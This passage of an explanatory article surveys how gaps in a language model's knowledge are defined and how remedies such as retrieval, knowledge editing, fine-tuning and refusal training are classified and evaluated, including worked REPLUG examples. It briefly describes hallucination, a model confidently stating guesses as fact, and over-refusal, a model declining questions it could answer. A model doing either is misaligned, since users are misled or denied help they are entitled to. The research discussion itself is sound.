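# How methods for handling what a language model does not know are classified, and how well each class works

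## What it means for a language model not to know something

A large language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It computes these probabilities using billions of numbers called parameters, or weights, which are set during training. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model processes a very large collection of text, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model learns facts this way, along with grammar and style. It gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" because its weights encode the association. It has no separate entry for France to look up. Researchers call answering from the weights alone, without documents or a search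 engine, closed-book answering.

A language model may fail to answer a question because its weights do not hold the fact, or because they hold it but the question does not elicit it. Developers can then give the model documents, change its weights, or train it to decline. The appropriate method depends on the kind of gap, and therefore on what it means for a model not to know something, which is hard to define.

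### Why facts are missing, and why a guess takes their place

One reason a model does not know a fact is that the fact was rare in its training text. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added fictional facts to the pretraining data and tracked their probabilities. Each exposure raised a fact's probability a little, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) measures the effect of frequency in OLMo, an open model. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the training text correlated at 0.93 with the probability of correct recall. Because the relationship is logarithmic, going from ten mentions to a hundred helps about as much as going from a hundred to a thousand.

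Language models also know less about specialised fields, because public text covers them thinly. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), gives the examples of ChatGPT's imprecise biomedical advice and its misstatements of law. Events after the training text ends are missing too, and a model's answers can be out of date even for the period the text covers. The survey cites work in which Meta's Llama 2, whose training text reached 2022, tended to give answers that reflected the state of things in 2019.

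A model that does not know something usually answers anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement presented as fact.

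These answers are perfectly formed because text about birthdays regularly gives a day and a month, and a model learns that pattern. The particular date follows no pattern, so a model that has not learned the date can only give a likely one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this intuition into a theorem, which holds even if the training text contains no errors. Their device is to use the model as a judge. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half plausible falsehoods drawn at random. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Call the share of statements that it misjudges m. The share of falsehoods in the model's own output is then at least

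2m − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the total they have in the training distribution. For birthdays both subtracted terms are small. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining tends to shrink δ. If the training text omits the dates, the model can hardly beat a coin toss as a judge, so m approaches one half and the bound approaches 1. Spelling has a pattern that a model can learn, so m is close to zero and the bound leaves room for a model that almost never misspells.

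A companion result shows that, in a simplified setting, a freshly pretrained model should hallucinate on at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear repeatedly, and models rarely get them wrong. Later training can reduce the guessing, although Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of models encourage it by giving no credit for "I don't know".

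### The threshold definition and the four types

A model's answer can change with the wording of the question and, because tokens are usually chosen with some randomness, from one attempt to the next. Researchers therefore need a rule for what counts as knowing. Li and colleagues extend a rule that Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*. They represent a piece of knowledge as a set Q of question-answer pairs, which contains every way of asking for the fact, each with its correct answer. The probability that the model, given question q, produces answer a is p(q, a). For an answer of several tokens, this is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so a two-token name whose tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has probability 0.72. The model passes the test for a pair if p(q, a) exceeds a threshold ε. Yin and colleagues set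 ε above 0.5, so whenever the model passes, the correct answer is more likely than all other answers combined.

Nobody can try every pair in Q, so testers use a finite part of it, written T below. Four types follow.

| Type of knowledge | Condition | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic known | p(q, a) > ε for every pair in T | What is the capital of France? |
| Prompt-sensitive known | p(q, a) > ε for at least one pair in Q, but p(q, a) < ε for at least one pair in T | Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? |
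| Model-specific unknown | Q is not empty, and p(q, a) < ε for every pair in Q | Who won last week's by-election? (to a model trained a year ago) |
| Model-agnostic unknown | Q is empty | What did Cleopatra eat on the morning of her tenth birthday? |

The Boardwalk question comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026). A model may correctly answer that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk but fail when it is given the club and asked for the band. Apart from the last row, the examples are only typical, because which row a fact belongs in depends on the model.

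A small case with invented numbers shows how the rule works. Testers ask one model for the same fact in three wordings.

| Wording | Probability of "the Boardwalk" |
|---|---|
| Where did Oasis play their first gig? | 0.82 |
| At which venue did Oasis first perform in public? | 0.64 |
| Which club hosted the first Oasis concert? | 0.31 |

With ε at 0.5, two wordings pass and one fails, so the fact is prompt-sensitive known. If the test left out the last wording, the same fact would be prompt-agnostic known, although the model is unchanged. If ε were raised to 0.9 instead, all three wordings would fail and the fact would appear to be model-specific unknown knowledge. Three failures are not enough to establish that, because the condition for that type covers all of Q. A fourth wording with a probability of 0.93 would pass and make the fact prompt-sensitive known again.

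### Why failed questions cannot prove a fact absent

If a model states a fact correctly in response to one wording of a question, that is enough to show that the fact is in its weights. Showing that the fact is absent would require every possible wording to fail, and Yin and colleagues call the number of wordings nearly infinite. Testers may therefore record a fact as missing when a better wording would have retrieved it.

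Yin and colleagues measured how much phrasing affects which facts a model appears to know. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on PARAREL, a collection of facts with several hand-written phrasings each. The model got 34% of the facts right with one randomly chosen phrasing, and 55% when a fact counted as known if any of its phrasings worked. Using an algorithm to search for better wordings raised the figure to 71%. The algorithm starts from a human phrasing, shifts the prompt's numerical representation to make the correct answer more probable, penalises changes in meaning, and converts the result back into tokens. To check whether the search was leaking the answer into the prompt, they also ran it on a set of false facts. It produced the false answer in 3.4% of cases, compared with 1.3% for a single plain question, so leakage explains little of the gain.

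Rewording a question may matter less for newer models than it did for Llama 2. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 newer models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as "encoded" if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it in the article, and as "known" only if the model also answered four questions without that passage, two in each direction. Across 104 statistical comparisons, phrasing had no significant effect on the distribution of scores, although individual facts could still flip from one wording to another. The direction of the question did matter, and so did the rarity of the fact. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages, but it could directly recall only 63% of those. Overall, the strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts and failed to recall 26–34% of them without intermediate reasoning. Models built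 for such reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had missed when they could use it. A hundred words of context may help a model guess as well as remember, so the researchers tried to filter out guessable facts.

A model can fail to give the right answer even after many attempts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions to three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether a proposed answer is correct. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in any of the 1,000 attempts. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58 bus, though without the word "bus". BMW makes an engine also called B58, and Google's Gemma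 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.012 and the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", almost zero. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first. By the threshold rule, the model fails on this question, yet its activations contain enough information to distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones. The probe had an easier task than the model, because the researchers supplied the right answer and the probe only had to recognise it.

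A model can also retain traces of a fact after it can no longer use them to answer questions. In an experiment in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained a model on one fact after another until it could no longer answer questions about some of the earlier ones. For the forgotten facts they had taught by repeating a statement, about 69% of the original rise in the statement's log-probability remained.

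### Labelling facts by repeated sampling

Computing exact probabilities for many wordings takes a lot of work, and companies that sell access to a model often do not reveal them, so most researchers instead ask the same question several times and count the correct answers.

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, did this for 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia, with one question in Arabic and one in English for each fact. They chose Arab culture as a hard case because it includes many things that training text seldom mentions. Five open models, ranging from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to OpenAI's gpt-oss with 120 billion, answered every question eight times at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is). The researchers adapted an earlier scheme, SliCK, and labelled a fact known if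 at least 75% of the valid answers were correct, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise.

Eight draws are a small sample. If the model has a one-in-four chance of answering correctly on each draw, the chance of at most one correct answer in eight is 0.75⁸ + 8 × 0.25 × 0.75⁷, or about 37%, so the same fact can be labeled unknown on one run and weak on the next. If the chance is one in a hundred, the fact is labeled unknown more than 99% of the time. A retest of 5,004 facts on one model was consistent with this. In that retest, 98.9% of unknown labels and 93.3% of known labels stayed the same, but only 59.6% of weak labels did.

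The models lacked between 67% and 93% of the facts, depending on the model and the language. Even among the most-viewed tenth of the facts, every model lacked at least 58%. These shares are somewhat too high because the automatic grader misjudged 4.6–13.4% of answers, mostly by rejecting correct ones. The models also lacked many of the same facts. For pairs of models from different families, 75–91% of the facts that at least one model lacked were unknown to both, while 16–61% of the facts that at least one model knew were known to both. Some of this overlap in unknown facts is unavoidable because each model lacked most of the facts. But it exceeded chance in every pair, as one would expect if the models' training texts were missing the same information.

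Aijaz and colleagues argue that these facts really are missing. Of the facts labelled unknown, 91–98% never drew the right answer in any of the eight samples, and in three of the models, a probe of the activations could separate known from unknown facts before the model produced any tokens. Neither result settles whether the facts are absent or merely out of reach. The eight samples all used the same wording, and some of the hidden answers in *Inside-Out* did not appear even in a thousand samples. The probe may predict failure in either case. The researchers partly concede this, writing that the gap is real for practical purposes under either explanation. That is probably good enough for someone deciding whether to fetch a document.

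The result from Aijaz and colleagues does not conflict with Calderon and colleagues' finding that 95–98% of facts were encoded. Calderon and colleagues used more prominent facts and stronger models, and they gave the models a passage to continue. Aijaz and colleagues did not test for encoding, so their labels cannot show how many of the unknown facts were encoded. Their "unknown" is best read as "not available to an ordinary question".

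Unlike the labelling above, the method in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) needs no answer key. It uses entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, and treats low entropy as a sign that the question lies within the model's knowledge. It can therefore mistake an error for knowledge when a model is confidently wrong, as Gemma 2 was about BMW. Wang and Lu tested it on small, older models.

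### What the definition leaves open

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't define knowledge itself, which philosophers still dispute. They treat it as whatever the pairs in Q express. The pairs also cause a problem when the same answer can be written in more than one way. "NYC" and "New York City" can both correctly answer a question, but their probabilities sum to at most 1, so they cannot both exceed a threshold above 0.5. Graders avoid this problem by accepting any correct variant.

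The fourth type fits the formal scheme least well. Li and colleagues start with the set of all knowledge that people have, then define model-agnostic unknown knowledge as the part of that set that people do not have, which taken literally is empty. Starting from all conceivable knowledge, as Yin and colleagues do, would fix the definition. The survey also discusses ambiguous questions and matters of opinion under this heading, although people have several answers to these rather than none.

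Another difficulty is that a model might know something that people do not. Li and colleagues generally assume that this does not happen, but they allow for exceptions and note that research has not examined them systematically. Their scheme has no separate category for these exceptions. If a model produces a correct answer that no person yet knows, Q is still empty, and the answer falls in the same category as Cleopatra's breakfast until somebody checks it.

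## How surveys sort the remedies

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, the survey by Li and colleagues that sets out the four types of knowledge, sorts the remedies by whether the model has learned a fact and whether anyone knows it. If the model has learned the fact but does not produce it, a better question may be enough. If it never learned the fact, somebody has to supply it. If nobody knows the answer, the model can only respond that the answer is unknown. Other surveys sort the methods by when they act, by the stage of a model's life cycle, or by the reason for declining to answer, and some methods change class from one survey to the next.

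### The scheme of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues list four remedies for facts that a model states only under some wordings, all of which help it use what it has already learned. People can rewrite the prompt, ask the model to reason in steps, have it check and revise its answer, or change how it selects tokens. One token-selection technique compares the model's token probabilities with those of a smaller model and favours tokens that have a much higher probability in the larger one.

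The scheme has three classes for model-specific unknown knowledge. The first is retrieval, in which a system fetches text from an outside source and adds it to the model's input. Pre-generation retrieval does this before the model starts to answer. Researchers try to improve it by rewriting the user's query, by training the search component on how well the model answers with the retrieved documents, or by placing another component between the search component and the model. On-demand retrieval fetches documents while the model is answering. Low confidence or the model's assessment of its draft may trigger a search, and some systems search in rounds.

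The second class is knowledge editing, which changes a model's behaviour on chosen facts without general retraining. Li and colleagues divide it by the kind of memory it uses:

- Explicit memory is a pool of corrections outside the model. When a question matches a stored correction, the system puts the correction into the prompt.
- Implicit memory consists of parts inside the network that respond to particular inputs. They may be extra neurons, small blocks of additional weights, or a codebook, which pairs stored patterns of internal activity with replacements.
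- Methods with no added memory rewrite the model's original weights. Some first locate the weights that matter most for a fact, and others train a second network to work out the change.

Fine-tuning, the third class, continues the model's training on text that contains the new facts. The text may be a list of single facts, a set of synthetic documents, or material arranged by the categories of a specialised field.

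For model-agnostic unknown knowledge, Li and colleagues list refusal and clarifying questions. A developer can prompt a model to judge whether a question concerns something unknown, or train it to decline, using example answers such as "I don't know" or rewards for declining at the right time. Li and colleagues include clarifying questions only because they count ambiguous questions as model-agnostic unknowns. "When does the match start?" has no single answer until the user names the match, but clarification would not help a model answer what Cleopatra ate on her tenth birthday.

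Li and colleagues order the three classes of methods for model-specific unknowns by how much they change the model's parameters. Retrieval changes none, editing changes or adds a few, and fine-tuning can change all of them. The same criterion separates refusal through prompting, which changes no parameters, from refusal through training, which does. The scheme uses timing only to separate pre-generation retrieval from on-demand retrieval. Timing could not separate fine-tuning from direct edits to the parameters, because developers finish both before the user asks anything.

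Li and colleagues define the middle class, "parametric knowledge editing", as modifying specific parameters. This is an obvious flaw in the ordering, because the class also includes methods that keep a pool of corrections outside the model and leave its parameters unchanged.

### Other ways to divide the methods

An older survey, *Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2023), divides the methods into only two classes, knowledge editing, which updates part of a model's parameters, and retrieval, which leaves them unchanged. It places a group of methods called input editing under knowledge editing, although they only change the prompt. One of them, KAPING, looks up relevant facts in a knowledge graph (a database of entities and the relations between them) and adds them to the question, which makes it a retrieval method by the survey's own definitions.

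In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) cover hallucination in general, so they sort methods into four families, based on prompts, retrieval, reasoning and training. They place KAPING under retrieval, which they divide by whether it happens before, during or after generation, a split they take from an earlier survey. Their example of retrieval after generation is RARR, which writes queries about the claims in a finished answer, fetches evidence, and edits the answer where the evidence conflicts with it.

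The scheme of Li and colleagues covers searches made before or during the answer, so it has no obvious place for RARR, which searches afterward. The omission matters because such a check does not depend on the model detecting that it lacks a fact. It can examine confident claims as well as hesitant ones, though it requires more searching and a second pass over the text. Alansari and Luqman's three-way split is not clear-cut either, since one of the systems they place "during" generation, like RARR, starts with a complete response, which it then revises over several rounds of feedback.

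Dividing remedies by the stages of a model's life causes more problems. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) distinguish mitigation, which happens after the main pretraining, from prevention, which happens before or during the development of the underlying model. They divide each into measures that concern data, training and inference (when a finished model produces answers). They count retrieval and model editing as mitigation, and fine-tuning and injecting structured knowledge as prevention.

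But fine-tuning also comes after pretraining, and the survey lists further training on fact-checked text under mitigation, as "post-training data augmentation". Retrieval also appears on both sides. Under prevention it is called "knowledge grounding", and Lamba and colleagues cite the same study by Ram and colleagues for both entries. They acknowledge the categories overlap and say they place each technique by its main role. The distinction still helps in deciding who can act, because a company that buys access to a finished model can add a search engine but cannot clean the pretraining data.

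Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, cover only abstention, and they separate the reasons for it more carefully than the broader surveys do. They look at the decision from three sides: whether the question can be answered, whether the model is confident in its answer, and whether the exchange accords with human values. The third covers safety and requests for personal opinions, which have little to do with missing facts. Each side gets a score between 0 and 1, written a for answerability, c for confidence and h for human values. A further score r says how far the system should abstain:

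- r = 1, full abstention, if any of a, c and h is 0;
- r = 0, a normal answer, if all three are 1;
- r = M(a, c, h) in every other case, where M is a rule that the designer chooses, such as a weighted average or a threshold.

If the designer tells the system to abstain whenever a score falls below 0.5, it will decline a question about Cleopatra's breakfast, which has an a of 0, however confident the model is. A question about Adam Kalai's birthday, which DeepSeek-V3 guessed wrongly three times, has an a of 1 because Kalai knows the date, so the system declines only if c is below 0.5. The system may answer "I don't know" to both questions, but the designer could use the scores to tell the two cases apart and offer a search in the second.

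Wen and colleagues sort the methods by stage: pretraining, alignment (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour) and inference. They found no research on abstention during pretraining. They further divide the inference methods by whether the system examines the question, the model's internal state while it works, or the finished answer.

Other researchers choose the number of classes to suit their purpose. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) uses only two, retrieval and parameter updating, because it is about parameter updating. *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (2025) uses four, one of which is adapters, small trainable modules attached to a frozen model. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) use three in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*: editing, knowledge placed in the prompt, and continued training.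 They also point out that a developer can combine changes to the weights with changes to the prompt, so a working product may belong to several classes.

### Methods that fit badly

Editing with an external memory is the most disputed case. These methods keep a knowledge base outside the model and query it during generation. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies them as retrieval "rather than genuine parameter editing methods" because they leave the parameters unchanged. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) classifies them the same way, in almost the same words. The two papers share two authors, Wei Liu and Zhiying Deng, so their agreement is weak evidence of a wider consensus.

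Other papers keep the older usage of "editing". *MedREK* (2025), a paper on medical models, counts retrieval from an external memory as one of three kinds of editing. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) defines in-context editing by the formula P* = P + ⟨d₁, …, dₘ⟩, where P is the original prompt, the d's are short demonstrations selected by a retriever, and the model's parameters stay frozen. The same formula would define pre-generation retrieval if the d's were documents.

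The remaining difference is in the text that the system adds. An ordinary retrieval system supplies a document and leaves the model to infer what follows from it. IKE, an in-context editing method that Feng and colleagues describe, supplies three kinds of example, labelled copy, update and retain. These examples are meant to make the model apply the new fact to related questions without changing its other answers.

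Liu and colleagues seem right about memories made of text, at least for readers who want to know how a method can fail. Such a memory has the weaknesses they list for retrieval: the system must find the right entry, the entry takes up space in the prompt, and the lookup takes time. Their argument is less convincing for GRACE, which looks up a replacement for the activity in one layer of the network from a codebook and adds no text to the prompt. Both 2026 papers cite GRACE twice, once among the methods they call retrieval and once among those that add memory modules to the model. Separating explicit from implicit memory would give a clearer classification.

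Refusal training poses a different problem for sorting by parameter change, because it changes a model's weights without adding facts. In *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), the researchers put every question in a training set to the model, keep the answers it gets right, and replace the ones it gets wrong with "I don't know". They then train a probe on the model's internal activity to estimate its confidence, use the probe to select examples, and fine-tune the model on those. Sorting by parameter change puts this method with fine-tuning, where Alansari and Luqman place "I don't know" training. But a user who wanted the answer gets no more from it than from a prompt that tells the model to decline.

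The same procedure shows why refusal fits poorly in the category of things nobody knows. Its training questions come with correct answers, so people know every one of them. The model learns to decline the questions it got wrong, which makes refusal mainly a remedy for model-specific unknowns. Li and colleagues note that existing refusal methods do not distinguish the two kinds of unknown, which hurts users when the question does have an answer. "I don't know" is a complete reply to a question about what Cleopatra ate for breakfast, but if the question is about last week's by-election, the model should also search or at least suggest looking elsewhere.

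Test collections separate questions that have no answer from questions whose answers a model has not learned. Wen and colleagues list SelfAware and Known Unknown Questions, which contain the first kind, separately from ElectionQA23, which asks about 2023 elections that models with older training text could not have learned about. A model could recognise unanswerable questions and still invent election results.

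### One question put to every class

The table sorts the remedies by when they act, what they change and whether they supply the missing fact.

| Class | When it acts | What it changes | Does it supply the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-generation retrieval | After the question, before the answer | The input | Yes, if the search finds it |
| On-demand retrieval | During the answer, if the system sees a need | The input | Yes, if a search starts and finds it |
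| Editing with explicit memory | Developers store the fact in advance; the system looks it up after the question | The input | Yes, for stored facts |
| Editing with implicit memory | Before the question | Added parts of the network | Yes, for edited facts |
| Editing without added memory | Before the question | A small share of the original weights | Yes, for edited facts |
| Fine-tuning | Before the question | Many or all weights, or an added set | Yes, if the model learns it from the text |
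| Prompted refusal | After the question | The input | No |
| Trained refusal | Training comes before the question | The weights | No |
| Clarifying questions | After the question, before the answer | The input, through the user's reply | No, only detail about what the user means |

A question can move from one half of the scheme to the other without any change in the model. Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister of the United Kingdom on 20 July 2026, as ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *Andy Burnham becomes UK's next prime minister after meeting with King Charles* (2026). A year earlier, the name of the prime minister in August 2026 was a model-agnostic unknown. It is now a model-specific unknown for a model whose training text ends before that summer, which will probably answer "Keir Starmer" if asked closed-book who the prime minister is.

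Pre-generation retrieval handles the question well because the system searches whether or not the model seems to need it, and almost any recent news page will name Burnham. It can still fail if the search returns an old page, or if the model answers from its weights instead of the document.

On-demand retrieval is riskier for facts that have changed, because the model may confidently state an old answer that its training text repeated many times. *From Memorization to Absorption* describes how partial knowledge can be enough to produce a confident error, without the model detecting that it needs outside information. A search triggered by low confidence may then never start. A rule that always looks up current office-holders would avoid the problem, but someone has to anticipate the need for it.

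Before editing, someone must notice the change of government. With an explicit memory, developers store a sentence about Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, and the system must identify it as also relevant to "Who lives at 10 Downing Street?" With a direct edit, they alter the weights so that the model completes "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is" with "Andy Burnham". This may not correct related facts. Burnham had become leader of the Labour Party the week before and had until recently been mayor of Greater Manchester, so an edited model might name him as prime minister but still describe him as mayor.

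Fine-tuning on the news from July could cover the related facts together, if the model learns them. It costs more, and the fine-tuned model goes out of date in the same way. Burnham is the seventh British prime minister in ten years, so a stored answer to this question has tended to last less than two years.

A model could avoid the error by declining to answer, perhaps with a note that its information ends in early 2026 and the office may have changed hands. Refusal training does not reliably produce this behaviour. If researchers had applied the procedure from *Purging the Gray Zone* in the spring of 2026, when "Keir Starmer" was the correct answer, they would have classified the question as a known fact, and training would have reinforced an answer that was about to become wrong. A clarifying question would not help either, since the user's meaning is clear.

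### A yardstick for the evidence

Li and colleagues point out that there is no standard benchmark for comparing the classes of remedy. Experiments on retrieval, editing and refusal use different models, questions and measures of success, so their main results cannot be compared directly. Five conditions help readers judge how much weight to give a result.

Researchers should show that the model lacked the facts beforehand, because otherwise a gain might come from better recall. *CalibraRL* (2026) notes that one wrong answer is not enough to show this, which is also a reason not to sort training questions by a single attempt. Events after the end of the training text are the safest choice. Abonizio and colleagues used Llama 2, whose training text ends in September 2022, and asked it 468 questions about 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024. Invented facts are also certain to be absent, but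 they can test whether developers can replace a fact that the model has already learned well. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization*, for example, describes teaching a model that the official language of Brazil is Spanish.

The models should also be reasonably current, which can conflict with the first condition. Llama 2 suited Abonizio and colleagues because it was old, but much stronger models existed by the time of their 2025 study. Editing research lags further behind. Chen and colleagues tested their 2026 method on Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. Such choices are usual in their field, and outsiders cannot edit the weights of closed commercial models. Still, results can change with the model, as when rewording a question affected Llama 2 differently from newer models.

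In a realistic test, the model writes its own answers to questions like those users ask, and any search can fail. Some editing scores relax the first condition through teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks its prediction at each step. An early mistake therefore does not affect later predictions. Chen and colleagues report such a score alongside a stricter one that requires the model to produce the exact answer unaided.

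A realistic test also checks whether the model can use a new fact. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on published comparisons of cancer treatments. One update states that the drug combination FULV is inferior to the combination IFL for a certain use in colon cancer. The researchers asked the model the original question, then reworded it, reversed the order of the treatments, asked for an open comparison, and finally asked for a treatment recommendation without mentioning the comparison.

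One study tested 12 methods of editing, further training and retrieval on five models, using 283 updates from 2025 onward in weekly batches. Most methods greatly improved answers to the original questions and their rewordings, but none meaningfully improved open comparisons or recommendations.

The models had only 4 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better. GPT-4o scored the open answers. On 100 responses that two clinicians also scored, its ratings correlated with their consensus at 0.83 for comparisons and 0.64 for recommendations, so its scores for recommendations are less reliable.

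Side effects need measuring for every class, including those that don't change the model's weights. Thede and colleagues pair each update with a question about a different condition in the same group of cancers, to see whether the update disrupts related knowledge. Abonizio and colleagues tracked the average score on seven general tests and found that retrieval often lowered it more than further training did. This may be because, as Li and colleagues note, retrieved documents can add noise when the model already knows the answer. For refusal, the side effect is over-refusal, where the model declines questions it could have answered correctly.

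Finally, another team should be able to repeat the result with different models and questions. Wen and colleagues report a disagreement over refusal training. The paper introducing R-Tuning, a well-known method, argued that the ability to decline carries over from one task to another, while a separate group found that such training struggles to generalise across subject areas and models. A method's inventors choose the models, questions and rival methods for its first test, and a second team can check how much the result depended on those choices.

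## Retrieval before the answer: REPLUG and fixed retrieval

Pre-generation retrieval runs one search for every question before the model answers. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is engineers' usual name for this combination of search and answer. The model does not need to have learned the answer, but the system has to find a passage that states it, and the model has to read that passage correctly.

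### The pipeline

Developers carry out the first two steps in advance. The system repeats the others for each question.

1. Developers split a collection of documents into passages, often of about a hundred words.
2. An encoder, which is a small neural network, turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The embeddings go into an index built for fast search.
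3. When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into an embedding too.
4. The system ranks the passages by how similar their embeddings are to the question's. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way.
5. It adds the best few passages, typically 5 to 20, to the question.
6. The model generates an answer from the combined text.

The encoder and index form the retriever. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (Li et al.) lists three improvements that act at different points in this pipeline.

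Rewriting the query helps because a clear question can still work poorly as a search query. "Who took over when Starmer left?" resembles many pages about Keir Starmer, while "UK prime minister August 2026" is more likely to find pages about Andy Burnham. A 2023 system by Ma and colleagues, which the survey cites, trains a small language model to write search queries that lead the answering model to correct answers.

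In Google's cloud service, a language model reorders the retrieved passages by their relevance to the question before passing them to the model that answers it (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*).

REPLUG ("retrieve and plug") is the survey's example of training the retriever based on how well the answering model does with the retrieved passages.

### How REPLUG works

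Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, wanted a method for models that outsiders can use only through a company's interface. They therefore left the answering model's weights alone. At the time, models could read only a limited amount of text at once, so REPLUG runs the model separately on each passage and averages the results:

p(y | x, D′) = Σ λ(d, x) · p(y | d ∘ x), summed over the passages d in D′

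Here x is the question plus any part of the answer already written, y is a possible next token, D′ is the set of retrieved passages, and d ∘ x is a passage followed by x. The weight λ depends on the cosine similarity s between passage and question:

λ(d, x) = e^s(d, x) / Σ e^s(d′, x), with the sum again running over D′

Suppose the question is who the prime minister of the United Kingdom is, the system retrieves two passages, and each surname is a single token. The numbers in this example are invented.

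| Passage | Similarity | Weight | Probability of "Burnham" | Probability of "Starmer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report, July 2026 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Profile of the government, 2025 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.50 | 0.43 |

"Burnham" wins narrowly. If the old profile had the higher similarity, "Starmer" would win by 0.52 to 0.42. That could easily happen, because similarity mostly reflects a passage's topic, and both passages are about the prime minister. The weights also do little to separate good passages from bad ones. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so one passage can count at most about 7.4 times as much as another, and the usual difference is far smaller.

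Training the retriever should help with this. Shi and colleagues split each of 800,000 stretches of text into a 128-token query and the 128 tokens that followed it. They retrieved 20 passages for each query and computed two probability distributions over them. The retriever's distribution, P, is proportional to e^(s/0.1). The language model's distribution, Q, is proportional to e^(p/0.1), where p is the probability the model assigns to the true continuation when given that passage. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, a measure of how much the two distributions differ.

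In the example, suppose the retriever wrongly prefers the old profile, giving it a similarity of 0.8 and the news report 0.6. P then gives the profile 0.88 and the report 0.12. The model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 after the report and 0.02 after the profile, so Q puts almost everything on the report. The divergence is about 7.4. If training swaps the two similarities, the divergence falls to about 0.7. Nobody has to label passages as good or bad, because training uses the model's own probabilities instead. The developers must recompute the index as the encoder changes, which Shi and colleagues did every 3,000 training steps.

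The REPLUG paper tests the method on Codex, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, using ten passages per question from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two standard sets of factual questions.

| Set-up | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | 40.6 | 73.6 |
| Codex with ten passages in one prompt | 44.2 | 76.0 |
| REPLUG, retriever as it came | 44.7 | 76.8 |
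| REPLUG, retriever trained | 45.5 | 77.3 |

Shi and colleagues report relative gains over Codex alone of 12.0% and 5.0%, which are 4.9 and 3.7 percentage points. Most of the gain came from giving the model passages. Averaging and retriever training together added only 1.3 points over simply joining the passages in one prompt, and the figures for that simpler method come from a different team. Shi and colleagues trained the retriever using GPT-3 Curie, a much smaller model than Codex, so the benefit of training carried over to a model not used in it.

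These results are from early 2023 and do not show that Codex lacked the facts beforehand. Another experiment in the paper better shows where retrieval helps. When the researchers added a relevant document to a passage about the Chinese poet Li Bai, GPT-2's predictions improved most at the poet's name, which was rare in the model's training text. Random documents made GPT-3 Curie's predictions worse.

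REPLUG also needs the model's token probabilities, which companies often withhold. A system without them can still run the model on each passage separately and take a majority vote among the answers. Liu, Yavuz and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Uncertainty and Using Post-fusion as Fallback Improves Retrieval Augmented Generation*, compared this voting method with joining the passages in one prompt. They first removed questions a model could answer without retrieved passages, and made sure one of the five passages held the answer.

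With the passages joined in one prompt, ChatGPT still replied "unknown" to 19.9% of the Natural Questions set. Voting cut this to 7.4%, but in 12.0% of cases a wrong answer outvoted the right one. That error rate rose to 22% with 50 passages, presumably because most of the extra passages lacked the answer. The best results came from using the vote only when the joined prompt produced "unknown", which raised exact matches from 38.1% to 42.9%.

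### Rare and well-known facts
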